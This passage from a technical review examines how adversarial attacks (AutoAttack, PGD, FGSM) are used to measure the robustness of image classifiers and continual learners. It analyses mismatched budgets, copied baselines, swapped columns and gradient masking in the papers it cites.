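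Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted versions of APGD-DLR on 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The targeted version left lower accuracy on 35 of them. On one model, accuracy was 48.4% under the untargeted version and 35.9% under the targeted one. The comparison somewhat favours the targeted version, which had nine runs to the untargeted version's five. On MNIST the untargeted version was usually stronger, but Square Attack was stronger than either.

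### The evaluation of 2020

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers, each at the budget its paper had used. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure for all but one model. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. The exception was a model by Qin and colleagues, which had 52.84% accuracy under AutoAttack and a published figure of 52.81%. They had run PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

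The gap between the attacks varied enormously from one model to the next. These are five of the CIFAR-10 models, with accuracy in per cent. The budget is 8/255 for the first three and 0.031 for the others:

| Model | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Pang, with adversarial training | 80.89 | 57.07 | 43.50 | 44.06 | 49.73 | 43.48 | 55.0 |
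| Pang, without adversarial training | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

For the model by Mądry and colleagues, APGD-CE alone came within 0.71 points of the whole ensemble, so the other three attacks added little. For the second model by Pang and colleagues, APGD-CE left accuracy at 89.48%, although the model had no measurable robustness. That model would rank first in the table under APGD-CE, but it ranks last under the ensemble. No fixed correction can convert accuracy under a cross-entropy attack into AutoAttack accuracy, because the correction would have to be under 1 point for the first of these models and 89 points for the second.

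APGD-T was the most reliable single attack. It was less than 12 points behind the best of the four on every model, whereas APGD-CE was up to 89 points behind, Square Attack up to 70 and FAB-T up to 59.

Most of the defences in these results date from 2018 to 2020, too early for their papers to have used AutoAttack. RobustBench made it the standard test in October 2020. The gaps between published and AutoAttack accuracies soon shrank, at least among the strongest models. In the last CIFAR-10 list that Croce and Hein kept on AutoAttack's own page, the top four models' published accuracies are within 0.04 points of the AutoAttack figures. Testing a new defence only with PGD still risks overestimating its robustness, as the 2020 results showed.

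### Models with random outputs

Some defences add randomness, so the same image can get a different prediction each time, and a single gradient reflects only one random draw. AutoAttack has a separate version for these models, which averages 20 gradients at the same point before each step, a form of expectation over transformation (EoT). This version runs only APGD-CE and untargeted APGD-DLR. It leaves out FAB because FAB's adversarial examples lie almost on the decision boundary, where a slight random change can restore the correct prediction.

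Cross-entropy is more useful against randomised defences than against deterministic models. Maximising it lowers the model's confidence in the correct class, and an image deep inside the wrong region stays misclassified under more of the random variation. In Croce and Hein's nine tests of such defences, APGD-CE was usually the strongest attack. Accuracy was lower than published in all nine tests and more than 10 points lower in seven. For one model by Grathwohl and colleagues, accuracy at 8/255 fell from the published 47.6% to 9.9%, whereas Square Attack alone left accuracy at 79.3%.

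AutoAttack also checks each altered image only once, so if the model's outputs vary randomly, an attack's apparent success or failure may be luck. *AutoAttackFix* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changed the code to evaluate each candidate 20 times and keep the one with the lowest accuracy. This raised the attack's success rate by up to 10 percentage points on diffusion-based purification, a defence that uses a generative model to clean the image before classifying it.

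### What it costs

The four attacks differ greatly in how much compute they use and in what they contribute. *Less is more?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured both on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, using three adversarially trained models and one that relies on masked gradients. The table gives cumulative figures for the first adversarially trained model and the one with masked gradients. A query is one forward or backward pass through the network.

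| Attacks run so far | Trained model: success (%) | Queries per image | Minutes | Masked model: success (%) | Queries per image | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 28.6 | 196 | 1.2 | 65.6 | 142 | 0.3 |
| + APGD-T | 32.2 | 1,440 | 9.3 | 76.7 | 610 | 3.3 |
| + FAB-T | 32.2 | 3,290 | 20.9 | 76.7 | 1,210 | 6.0 |
| + Square | 32.2 | 6,683 | 40.9 | 86.3 | 1,766 | 11.6 |

On the adversarially trained model, FAB-T and Square Attack used more than three quarters of the queries but found no new adversarial examples. The other two adversarially trained models gave almost the same result. On the masked model, Square Attack added almost 10 points to the attack success rate. The masked model also took fewer queries to test, because the earlier attacks left fewer images for the later ones.

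Melis and colleagues conclude that the last two attacks, FAB-T and Square Attack, are not worth the extra computation for models that do not mask gradients. But nobody knows whether a new defence masks gradients before testing it, and Square Attack is one way to check. These figures give less reason to run FAB-T, which added nothing for the masked model either. However, FAB-T was the strongest single attack on several of the 2020 models. On one by Wang and Zhang, accuracy was 31.2% under FAB-T, 33.6% under APGD-T and 29.4% under the full ensemble.

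For a continual learner, the computing time grows with the number of tasks. Filling in the accuracy matrix for ten tasks takes 55 evaluations, because each task is tested after the stage in which the model learns it and after every later stage. With 1,000 test images per task and a model as large and robust as the first one above, this would take about 37 hours on the same graphics card. The bottom row alone, which is enough to calculate average robust accuracy, would take about 7 hours. A less robust learner would take less time, but some unusual models take far longer. For classifiers that work on the weights of a small network fitted to each image, *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) reports 427 seconds for a single image that goes through all four attacks.

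Researchers therefore often run only part of the ensemble. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the gradient-based attacks from 100 steps to 40 and uses a quarter of the test images. The paper acknowledges that some borderline images survive as a result. Its comparison among its own models is fair because they all had the same test, but their accuracies are probably a little higher than standard AutoAttack would give. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object that AutoAttack has no setting for trading accuracy against computation, and their adjustable ensembles match or beat it on most of the defences they tested.

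### Current defaults and warnings

Croce and Hein changed two of AutoAttack's four attacks in August 2020, replacing APGD-DLR and FAB with their targeted versions. Results from before then may come from the weaker, untargeted ensemble. The official code still uses the defaults described above. As of September 2025, the repository had last changed in May 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

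The code offers three alternatives to the standard version. "Plus" adds untargeted APGD-DLR and untargeted FAB and gives the untargeted attacks five restarts each. "Rand" is for models with random outputs. "Custom" lets the user pick any subset of attacks and change their settings, so "we used AutoAttack" could describe anything from a single Auto-PGD run to the full ensemble. Each attack uses a new random seed unless the user sets one.

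AutoAttack requires a model that returns logits and takes pixel values between 0 and 1. Training code often breaks the second requirement by rescaling images before they reach the network. If the attack works on the rescaled values, a budget of 8/255 no longer means a change of at most 8 on the original 0–255 pixel scale. Moving the rescaling inside the model solves this.

Since September 2021, the code has also checked for models that the standard version may not suit. Before the attacks begin, it tests whether:

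- the outputs change when the same images go through the model twice
- the outputs look like probabilities instead of logits
- the model runs an optimisation of its own while classifying
- there are enough classes for the targeted attacks.

After running its attacks, AutoAttack checks whether Square Attack broke images that had survived the gradient-based attacks, which is a sign of gradient masking. If so, it only gives a warning and still reports a robust accuracy, which looks the same in a results table as one from a run without warnings.

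## How far do the three attacks disagree about the same continual learners?

On the single-task models in the previous section, a PGD-style attack and AutoAttack sometimes agreed to within a point and sometimes differed by almost 90 points. Ru and colleagues ran FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack on eight continual learning methods, and *SHIELD* later copied their figures as baselines for a new method. One of the eight methods ranked second under PGD and last under AutoAttack. However, the three attacks had different perturbation budgets, so some of the apparent disagreement may come from the budgets rather than from how well each attack searches.

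### Double gradient projection and its rivals

All eight methods share one defence, input-gradient regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = L + λ · ‖∇L‖

Here L is the cross-entropy loss, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and λ sets the strength of the penalty (50 for the MNIST benchmarks, 1 for the others). The penalty flattens the loss around each training image, so a small change to the image should affect the prediction less. The methods differ in how they protect earlier tasks. The first section described EWC, GPM and double gradient projection (DGP), the method that Ru and colleagues propose. GEM (gradient episodic memory; Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) stores 200 images from each earlier task and adjusts every weight update so that the loss on those images should not rise. The other four are SI, A-GEM, OGD and plain stochastic gradient descent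 (SGD), which has no protection for earlier tasks.

GPM protects only the output, while DGP also protects the slope of the output. A layer with two inputs and one output shows why the slope matters. Suppose an image from an earlier task has the inputs (1, 0). GPM lets the second weight change freely, because the second input is zero and the output for this image stays the same. If training on a new task raises that weight by 5, an attacker who can change the second input by 0.1 can move the output by an extra 0.5. DGP would block this increase in the weight because it changes the slope.

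After each task, DGP collects the inputs to every layer and the derivatives of those inputs with respect to the pixels. It then uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions in each of these two sets. In later tasks, DGP removes the part of every weight update that lies along these directions. This takes about twice the memory and computing time of GPM.

To save computation, Ru and colleagues add up the derivatives over all pixels, so DGP keeps only their sum stable. Derivatives of +5 and −5 at two pixels would cancel in the sum, but an ℓ∞ attacker can exploit each one separately, so robustness could in principle still decline. In the first layer, the derivatives are the weights themselves, and protecting them would freeze the layer. Ru and colleagues instead give each task its own first layer, and do the same for the baselines. The model therefore needs a task label for each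 image, which makes even the MNIST tests task-incremental.

The four benchmarks have ten tasks each. Permuted MNIST scrambles the pixels of the digit images differently for each task, and Rotated MNIST turns the digits by different angles. Split CIFAR-100 has ten classes per task, and Split miniImageNet has five classes of ImageNet photographs per task.

### GEM drops from second place to last

These are the average accuracies on Permuted MNIST after the last task, in per cent:

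| Method | AutoAttack | PGD | FGSM | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGP | 81.6 | 81.2 | 75.8 | 97.6 |
| GPM | 70.4 | 72.9 | 65.7 | 97.2 |
| EWC | 39.4 | 43.1 | 50.0 | 84.9 |
| OGD | 19.7 | 24.1 | 26.0 | 46.8 |
| SI | 14.3 | 16.5 | 22.3 | 36.9 |
| SGD | 14.1 | 15.4 | 21.8 | 36.8 |
| A-GEM | 14.1 | 19.7 | 22.9 | 48.4 |
| GEM | 12.1 | 75.5 | 72.8 | 96.4 |

DGP ranks first under all three attacks. GEM ranks second under FGSM and PGD, slightly ahead of GPM, but last under AutoAttack, below even plain SGD and 58 points behind GPM. Someone who tested only with PGD could reasonably have recommended GEM over GPM.

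GEM's backward transfer is −0.73 under AutoAttack and −0.09 under PGD. With ten tasks, a model's average accuracy on tasks it has just learned equals its final average accuracy minus nine tenths of its backward transfer. For GEM, this gives about 78% under AutoAttack (12.1 + 0.9 × 73) and about 84% under PGD (75.5 + 0.9 × 9). Accuracy under the two attacks therefore differed by about 6 points on newly learned tasks, but by 63 points at the end of training.

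The same calculation puts all eight methods between 76% and 85% under AutoAttack just after learning. GEM was about as robust as the others at that stage, and then lost almost all of its resistance to AutoAttack during later tasks while keeping most of its resistance to PGD. (The next section covers possible causes, including gradient masking.)

The pattern on Rotated MNIST is almost the same, with GEM at 11.9% under AutoAttack, 76.5% under PGD and 74.4% under FGSM. This may be weaker confirmation than it looks, because four of the eight methods (DGP, OGD, A-GEM and SGD) have exactly the same AutoAttack accuracy on both MNIST benchmarks. No method's figures match in any other column. A copying error between the two tables is at least as likely as a coincidence.

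GEM's unusual behaviour on the MNIST tasks does not carry over to Split CIFAR-100, where it scores 19.4% under PGD and 21.2% under AutoAttack. EWC has the largest gap on this dataset, falling from 23.2% and third place under PGD to 12.6% and a tie for fifth under AutoAttack.

### Three attacks with three budgets

The appendix by Ru and colleagues lists these attack settings, all in units of 1/255:

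| Benchmark | AutoAttack | PGD | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted and Rotated MNIST | ε = 20 | ξ = 2, δ = 40 | ξ = 25 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | ε = 2 | ξ = 1, δ = 4 | ξ = 4 |
| Split miniImageNet | ε = 2 | ξ = 1, δ = 4 | ξ = 2 |

The paper defines neither ξ nor δ and gives no step count for PGD. One symbol must be the perturbation budget and the other the step size. The FGSM column doesn't show which is which, because FGSM takes a single step of the full budget, so its step size and budget are equal.

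At least for FGSM and AutoAttack, the MNIST budgets are clear. FGSM used 25/255 and AutoAttack used 20/255. The GEM results can still be compared, because every image within 20/255 of the original is also within 25/255, so each adversarial example AutoAttack found also counts at the larger budget. If both attacks ran on the same models and images, with the same pixel scale, GEM's true robust accuracy at 25/255 is at most 12.1%, and the FGSM figure of 72.8% is too high by at least 60.7 points.

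Six of the eight methods kept more accuracy under FGSM than under AutoAttack, even though FGSM's budget was 5/255 larger. The exceptions were GPM and DGP. DGP's accuracy fell to 75.8% under FGSM, compared with 81.6% under AutoAttack, and FGSM's larger budget is enough to explain the difference.

The PGD results are harder to interpret. Ru and colleagues rank AutoAttack as the strongest attack, followed by PGD and then FGSM. If they are right, accuracy should be lowest under AutoAttack, higher under PGD and highest under FGSM. This holds for five of the eight methods on Permuted MNIST but only two on Rotated MNIST, or three if a tie counts. The meaning of the exceptions depends on how one reads the symbols.

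If ξ is the step size and δ the budget, PGD had a budget of 40/255 on MNIST, twice that of AutoAttack. AutoAttack was then often the strongest attack despite having the smallest budget, which would be impressive evidence of its strength. PGD must have worked badly, because GEM, GPM and DGP kept higher accuracy under PGD than under FGSM, even though PGD had a larger budget and took more steps. It may still have taken too few steps. An attack that starts from the original image and moves by 2/255 at a time needs 20 steps to reach the edge of a 40/255 budget. With ten steps it would get no further than 20/255, which is AutoAttack's budget. That would fit the results for DGP (81.2% under PGD and 81.6% under AutoAttack) and roughly those for GPM (72.9% and 70.4%). But this is a guess, and it doesn't explain the results on Split CIFAR-100, where four steps are enough to reach the edge and PGD still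 left higher accuracy than AutoAttack for seven of the eight methods.

If ξ is the budget and δ the step size, PGD had a budget of only 2/255 on MNIST, a tenth of AutoAttack's. Each step of 40/255 would move every pixel with a non-zero gradient to the edge of its allowed range. PGD should then usually be the weakest of the three attacks, and the published ranking would reflect budget size as well as search quality. GEM might keep 75.5% accuracy at 2/255 and only 12.1% at 20/255, in which case PGD and AutoAttack wouldn't disagree about it.

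The results favour the first reading. On Rotated MNIST, plain SGD has 9.9% accuracy under PGD and 14.1% under AutoAttack. On the second reading, PGD would have found more adversarial examples within 2/255 than AutoAttack found within 20/255, even though the larger region contains the smaller one. Accuracy is also lower under PGD than under AutoAttack for GEM on Split CIFAR-100 and DGP on Permuted MNIST, by smaller margins. On Permuted MNIST, PGD lowered DGP's accuracy by 16 points and FGSM lowered it by 22. It would also be odd for a budget of 2/255 to cause most of the loss that a budget of 25/255 causes.

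### SHIELD's weights and intervals

Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues posted the first version of *SHIELD* in June 2025, and the paper appeared at a computer vision conference in 2026. Unlike the methods above, *SHIELD* avoids forgetting with a hypernetwork, a second network that produces the classifier's weights. For each task, the hypernetwork takes a short vector, learned along with the task, and outputs a full set of weights. While the hypernetwork learns a new task, a penalty discourages changes to the weights it would produce for earlier tasks.

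The defence comes from interval bound propagation. The classifier processes a box containing every image within a given radius, rather than a single image, and computes an upper and a lower limit for each value in each layer. A linear layer processes the centre of the box as usual and multiplies the radius by the absolute values of the weights. In the earlier linear model, with weights (3, −1) and a margin of 0.5, a radius of 0.1 for each input gives the margin a radius of 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.4. The margin must therefore lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and because it is always positive, no attack within that radius can succeed. For this model the limits are exact and agree with the FGSM calculation. In a deep network the boxes grow from layer to layer and include values that no real image could produce, so the limits become too cautious.

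SHIELD trains on a combination of the ordinary loss and a worst-case loss, which is computed with the correct class at its lowest possible logit and every other class at its highest. If the correct class's lowest logit exceeds the highest logit of every other class, the prediction is certified for the whole box.

A variant called Interval MixUp trains on blends of two images. If a blend takes a share λ from one image and 1 − λ from the other, its box has |2λ − 1| times the full radius. The radius is therefore zero for an even blend and 80% of full size for a 90/10 blend. The smaller boxes give tighter limits and higher clean accuracy.

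The following table compares this variant with DGP, using the figures that Krukowski and colleagues print:

| Benchmark | Method | AutoAttack | PGD | FGSM | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | DGP | 81.6 | 81.2 | 75.8 | 97.6 |
| | SHIELD with mixup | 80.08 | 97.44 | 79.09 | 97.96 |
| Rotated MNIST | DGP | 81.6 | 82.6 | 78.6 | 98.1 |
| | SHIELD with mixup | 82.91 | 97.88 | 83.03 | 98.32 |
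| Split CIFAR-100 | DGP | 36.6 | 39.2 | 48.0 | 67.2 |
| | SHIELD with mixup | 63.08 | 62.39 | 46.48 | 67.45 |
| Split miniImageNet | DGP | 32.1 | 33.8 | 35.5 | 44.8 |
| | SHIELD with mixup | 57.90 | 58.47 | 54.10 | 62.67 |

SHIELD's lead is clearest on the two photographic benchmarks, where it is about 26 points ahead under AutoAttack. On Permuted MNIST, the ranking depends on the attack, with SHIELD 16 points ahead under PGD but 1.5 points behind under AutoAttack.

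Its rank there also depends on the radius it trains with. The model in the table trained with a radius of 0.01, or about 2.6/255. Krukowski and colleagues also trained a smaller version without mixup, at a radius of 25/255. That version reached 88.4% under AutoAttack, almost 7 points more than DGP, but its clean accuracy fell to 90.7%.

### One PGD column, probably two budgets

Krukowski and colleagues ran the attacks only on their own models and copied the rows for all the baselines in the paper's main results, including the DGP rows in the table above. They report using the same attack settings as Ru and colleagues, except for the number of PGD steps, which they had to choose themselves and set to 100. To reuse the settings, they also had to decide what ξ and δ meant.

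There is no record of how the symbols for the PGD settings were read on MNIST, but a further experiment gives a strong hint. SHIELD was also tested on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, divided into 40 tasks. For that test, PGD had a stated budget of 2/255 and a stated step size, δ, of 4/255. If δ also meant the step size on MNIST, PGD had a budget of 2/255 and a step size of 40/255 there.

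Their MNIST results fit that reading well. On Permuted MNIST, PGD lowered the mixup variant's accuracy by only half a point, from 97.96% to 97.44%. Its budget of 2/255 is within the model's training radius of about 2.6/255, so we would expect a very small loss. AutoAttack used a budget of 20/255, far beyond that radius, and reduced accuracy to 80.08%.

HNET, the hypernetwork method that SHIELD builds on, has no interval training and provides stronger evidence that PGD had a budget of 2/255. In the class-incremental setting on Permuted MNIST, its accuracy was 93.97% on clean images, 12.02% under FGSM, 3.96% under AutoAttack and 89.16% under PGD. If PGD had a budget of 40/255, the attack must have been badly broken, because its 100 steps failed to find adversarial examples for at least 77% of the images, although a single FGSM step had found them within 25/255. A budget of 2/255 explains the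 PGD result without any fault in the code, but it remains an inference because the supplement gives no PGD budget for MNIST.

On Permuted MNIST, DGP and SHIELD with mixup are within 4 points of each other in three of the four columns but 16 points apart in the PGD column. The simplest explanation is that Ru and colleagues ran PGD with a budget of 40/255, Krukowski and colleagues ran it with 2/255, and both sets of results were put in the same column. SHIELD's lead under PGD on the MNIST benchmarks should therefore be disregarded. The AutoAttack column is safer to compare because ε has only one meaning there and AutoAttack has no step size to choose.

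On Split CIFAR-100, the PGD budget in the SHIELD tests was probably also smaller than 4/255, since PGD left 62.39% accuracy while FGSM at 4/255 left only 46.48%. If the symbols mean the same as they do for TinyImageNet, the PGD budget was 1/255, but PGD left slightly less accuracy than AutoAttack did at 2/255, which suggests that both attacks used 2/255. Either way, FGSM looks like the strongest of the three attacks only because it was allowed larger changes. Krukowski and colleagues similarly attribute the low accuracy under FGSM to a mismatch between the training and testing budgets.

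Copying the baselines also hides differences in the models. Ru and colleagues trained every baseline with input-gradient regularisation, but the SHIELD tables list them simply as "GPM" or "EWC". On Split CIFAR-100 the two papers also use different versions of the AlexNet architecture, and SHIELD trained for 200 epochs per task compared with 100 for the baselines. Part of the 26-point lead under AutoAttack could come from these choices. (The number of random seeds differs too, which a later section covers.)

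### Swapped columns and mixed units

In the Split CIFAR-100 results of Ru and colleagues, all eight methods have higher accuracy under FGSM than on clean images. Plain SGD, for example, has 46.5% accuracy under attack and 19.4% without. Krukowski and colleagues assumed this was a mistake and swapped the two columns when they copied the table, as they explain in a note. After the swap, DGP has a clean accuracy of 67.2% and GPM 58.2%.

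The text of the earlier paper is evidence against the swap. Ru and colleagues write that DGP is slightly worse than GPM on clean CIFAR-100 images, which agrees with the columns as they printed them. The clean accuracies in the first section (48.0% for DGP and 53.7% for GPM) come from those columns. If the swap is right, they are FGSM results, and DGP's clean accuracy on this benchmark is 9 points higher than GPM's instead of lower.

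Backward transfer offers a check on the swap. Each method has its own way of protecting earlier tasks, but all eight use the same network and penalty, so their accuracies on a newly learned task should be similar. The calculation used for GEM above gives these ranges, depending on which columns one combines:

| Accuracy column, as first printed | Backward transfer column, as first printed | Accuracy just after learning, all eight methods (%) |
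|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FGSM | 69 to 73 |
| Clean | Clean | 59 to 64 |
| FGSM | Clean | 67 to 91 |

Accuracy and backward transfer are consistent within each of the original columns. The column labelled FGSM also starts out 5 to 13 points higher for each method, as a clean column should. One remark in the text counts against the swap, but this evidence for it seems stronger.

But Krukowski and colleagues swapped only the accuracies, not the backward transfer values. Their table therefore contains the combination in the last row, which would mean that plain SGD reached 91% on newly learned tasks and GPM only 67%. If the columns were the wrong way round, DGP's clean backward transfer is −0.06, and the −0.13 in the SHIELD table is its value under FGSM.

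The same column also mixes units. The copied values are fractions, so −0.13 means a loss of 13 points, but SHIELD's own values must be in percentage points. In an experiment that varies the weight of the worst-case loss, the standard setting has the same backward transfer as in the column, −0.41, and another setting has −8.39, which is impossible for a fraction. SHIELD with mixup therefore forgot less than half a point on Split CIFAR-100, while DGP forgot 13 points, or 6 after a full swap. Without converting the units, SHIELD appears to forget more than DGP. Krukowski and colleagues seem to have read the column this way, since they describe SHIELD's backward transfer on this benchmark as slightly worse than that of GPM and DGP.

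Their supplement also contains a result like the one they corrected. In a test of different ways to shrink the mixup boxes, one model's accuracy on Split miniImageNet is 59.2% under AutoAttack and 55.2% on clean images. Accuracy under AutoAttack cannot exceed clean accuracy if both figures come from the same model and images.

Ru and colleagues abbreviate average accuracy as ACC, while the SHIELD tables use AA. AA is also a common abbreviation for AutoAttack, and the SHIELD paper uses it for both, which can confuse readers comparing the two papers.

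### Where the budgets match

Two comparisons come close to a fair test, and in both the attacks mostly agree. The first covers the baselines on Split miniImageNet, where Ru and colleagues gave AutoAttack and FGSM the same budget of 2/255. They published these results only as a graph, so the numbers here are the ones Krukowski and colleagues took from it. Accuracy was 2.2 to 3.4 points higher under FGSM than under AutoAttack, and the eight methods rank in the same order under both. The evidence is limited because most of the methods score close to the 20% expected from random guessing among five classes, which leaves little room for the attacks to differ.

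The other comparison is the TinyImageNet test, with the same stated budget of 2/255 for PGD and AutoAttack:

| Method | AutoAttack | PGD | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| HNET | 46.37 | 45.30 | 63.83 |
| SHIELD with mixup | 51.78 | 52.83 | 64.33 |

Each model's accuracy differs by about a point between the two attacks, in opposite directions for the two models, and SHIELD is more accurate under both. Each model was trained only once, so a one-point difference means little. On Permuted MNIST, by contrast, HNET's accuracy was 85 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack. The setting and the images also differ, but mismatched budgets are the most likely reason for such a large gap.

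SHIELD's own results on Split miniImageNet are probably not a third matched comparison. With the settings of Ru and colleagues, FGSM and AutoAttack would both have a budget of 2/255. But accuracy was 54.1% under FGSM and 57.9% under AutoAttack, and a single-step attack should not lower accuracy almost 4 points more than the whole ensemble at the same budget. FGSM may have had the 4/255 budget that it had on TinyImageNet.

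For the unmatched results, the argument about nested budgets gives a minimum for what the attack itself must explain. These are the main cases on Permuted MNIST, with budgets in units of 1/255 and HNET in the class-incremental setting:

| Model | Weaker search (budget) | AutoAttack (budget 20) | Gap due to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | FGSM (25): 72.8% | 12.1% | at least 60.7 points |
| EWC | FGSM (25): 50.0% | 39.4% | at least 10.6 points |
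| HNET | FGSM (25): 12.02% | 3.96% | at least 8.1 points |
| GEM | PGD (40 or 2): 75.5% | 12.1% | at least 63.4 points if the budget was 40, otherwise unknown |
| HNET | PGD (probably 2): 89.16% | 3.96% | unknown |
| SHIELD with mixup | PGD (probably 2): 97.44% | 80.08% | unknown, possibly none |

GEM ranks second under both FGSM and PGD but last under AutoAttack. The fall from FGSM to AutoAttack is real, because FGSM had the larger budget. The fall from PGD to AutoAttack is probably real too, since the results of Ru and colleagues fit a PGD budget of 40/255 better than one of 2/255. Running PGD on the same GEM models at 20/255, with a stated step size and enough steps, would settle whether it is.

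## Why might a continual learner withstand PGD and fail under AutoAttack?

On Permuted MNIST, GEM kept 75.5% accuracy under PGD and 12.1% under AutoAttack. Gradient masking could explain such a gap. PGD would be following misleading gradients, while AutoAttack finds adversarial examples by other means. The best evidence on whether learning a sequence of tasks causes masking comes from two papers on adversarially trained continual learners. Mi, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* that it does. Cho and colleagues found a related change in the shape of the loss. Both groups ran 20-step PGD and AutoAttack with the same budget of 8/255.

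### How a sequence of tasks could mask gradients

One possible cause is a small replay buffer. If the buffer holds 200 images on Split CIFAR-10, a learner on its fifth task has about 25 stored images for each of the eight earlier classes, down from 5,000. If every batch pairs 32 new images with 32 stored ones, the learner sees each stored image about 50 times per epoch and each new image once. It may memorise the stored images, and the gradients it learns around them may then be a poor guide for other images. Mi and colleagues tested part of this explanation by comparing gradients at two buffer sizes.

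Logits that favour recent classes are another possible cause. A class-incremental learner trains mostly on images from new classes, which raises the logits of those classes and lowers the others. On an image from a new class, the correct logit may lead by so much that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes and PGD stalls. This link is untested. Both groups changed how the logits are trained, but neither reports how large the logits were or how often the gradients were zero.

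Training on later tasks can also change the shape of the loss. Adversarial training normally leaves the loss fairly flat around each training image, but nothing preserves this flatness when the learner trains on later tasks. A steeper loss lowers robustness by making every attack more effective, but it doesn't mask gradients. A more curved or jagged loss can mask them, because the slope at one point is a poor guide to the slope at the next. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning*, measured steepness in learners without a defence. On Split MNIST, the average size of the loss gradient grew as the learners added classes. Cho and colleagues measured changes in both slope and curvature. Neither group tested whether these changes caused PGD to miss adversarial examples.

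### Adversarial training speeds up forgetting

Mi and colleagues began with experience replay (ER), which stores a random selection of earlier images. They added standard adversarial training (AT), with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. These are the class-incremental results on Split CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 network, averaged over three seeds:

| Training | Buffer | Clean accuracy (%) | Clean forgetting (points) | Accuracy under PGD-20 (%) |
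|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes at once, with AT | – | 79.33 | – | 50.93 |
| ER | 200 | 48.80 | 60.00 | 0.27 |
| ER + AT | 200 | 28.18 | 80.58 | 17.86 |
| ER | 5,120 | 83.34 | 15.35 | 0.08 |
| ER + AT | 5,120 | 61.88 | 37.72 | 27.28 |

Forgetting here is the average drop from a task's best accuracy to its final accuracy. Adversarial training increased forgetting by more than 20 points at either buffer size. The increase was smaller in the task-incremental setting with the smaller buffer, where forgetting rose from 5.0 to 10.2 points.

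Cho and colleagues explain that attacks on new images raise the logits of old classes, and training pushes them back down. Mi and colleagues add that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a wrong class's logit equals the probability the model gives that class. If an attack raises an old class's probability from 5% to 40%, training pushes its logit down eight times as hard. During training, adversarial images did produce larger gradients than clean ones, especially early on.

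### Different gradients or misleading ones?

The evidence for masking comes from Mi and colleagues, who computed the cosine similarity between the gradients of a continual learner and those of a robust model trained on all classes at once. A similarity of 1 means the gradients point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. The similarities were low, at most about 0.4, and rose with the larger buffer. They conclude that a shortage of old images biases the gradients, so the learner trains on poorly aimed adversarial examples and gains less robustness. In an earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (2023), they describe this as a special kind of gradient obfuscation that occurs only in continual learning.

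Low gradient similarity is a weaker finding than gradient masking in the usual sense. Two models with different weights can have very different gradients, and each gradient may still work very well for attacking its own model. The low similarity therefore doesn't show that PGD fails on the continual learner. A better test is to run a stronger attack on the same model. If a small buffer causes PGD to fail, the gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack should shrink as the buffer grows.

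### Logit calibration and selective replay

Mi and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, anti-forgettable logit calibration, subtracts a correction from each logit before computing the training loss. Classes with fewer images get a larger correction. If a new class has 5,000 images and an old class has 100 stored ones, the old class's logit falls by log(50), or about 3.9, relative to the new one. This lowers the old class's probability in the loss, so training pushes its logit down less. Another constant, set to 3.5, strengthens the effect. Classes that have not yet appeared get the average correction.

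The second remedy, robustness-aware experience replay, changes which images the buffer stores. During the ten-step PGD attack used in training, the method counts how many times the attack succeeds on each image. Only images with a count below five can be stored, which excludes those closest to the decision boundary.

Mi and colleagues tested ER with five kinds of adversarial training. Besides AT, they used TRADES, which penalises changes in the output under attack; FAT, which stops each training attack as soon as it succeeds; LBGAT, which copies logits from a model trained on clean images; and SCORE, which uses a squared-error loss. They added their own remedies to the AT and TRADES versions. The class-incremental accuracies with the smaller buffers were, in per cent:

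| Method | CIFAR-10: PGD-20 | CIFAR-10: AutoAttack | CIFAR-100: PGD-20 | CIFAR-100: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER + AT | 17.86 | 16.94 | 5.66 | 5.54 |
| ER + TRADES | 15.72 | 15.53 | 5.43 | 5.11 |
| ER + FAT | 15.14 | 14.81 | 5.35 | 5.23 |
| ER + LBGAT | 16.65 | 16.56 | 6.16 | 5.82 |
| ER + SCORE | 2.40 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| ER + AT + remedies | 18.40 | 18.16 | 7.13 | 6.68 |
| ER + TRADES + remedies | 19.85 | 18.35 | 9.93 | 7.50 |

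The next table gives the gap (PGD accuracy minus AutoAttack accuracy, in points) for every buffer size and both settings:

| Method | Class-incremental, CIFAR-10: 200 | 5,120 | CIFAR-100: 500 | 2,000 | Task-incremental, CIFAR-10: 200 | 5,120 | CIFAR-100: 500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER + AT | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.19 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −2.21 | −2.88 |
| ER + TRADES | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.34 | −0.17 | −0.16 | −0.80 | −2.51 |
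| ER + FAT | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.19 | −0.27 | −0.15 | −2.98 | −3.27 |
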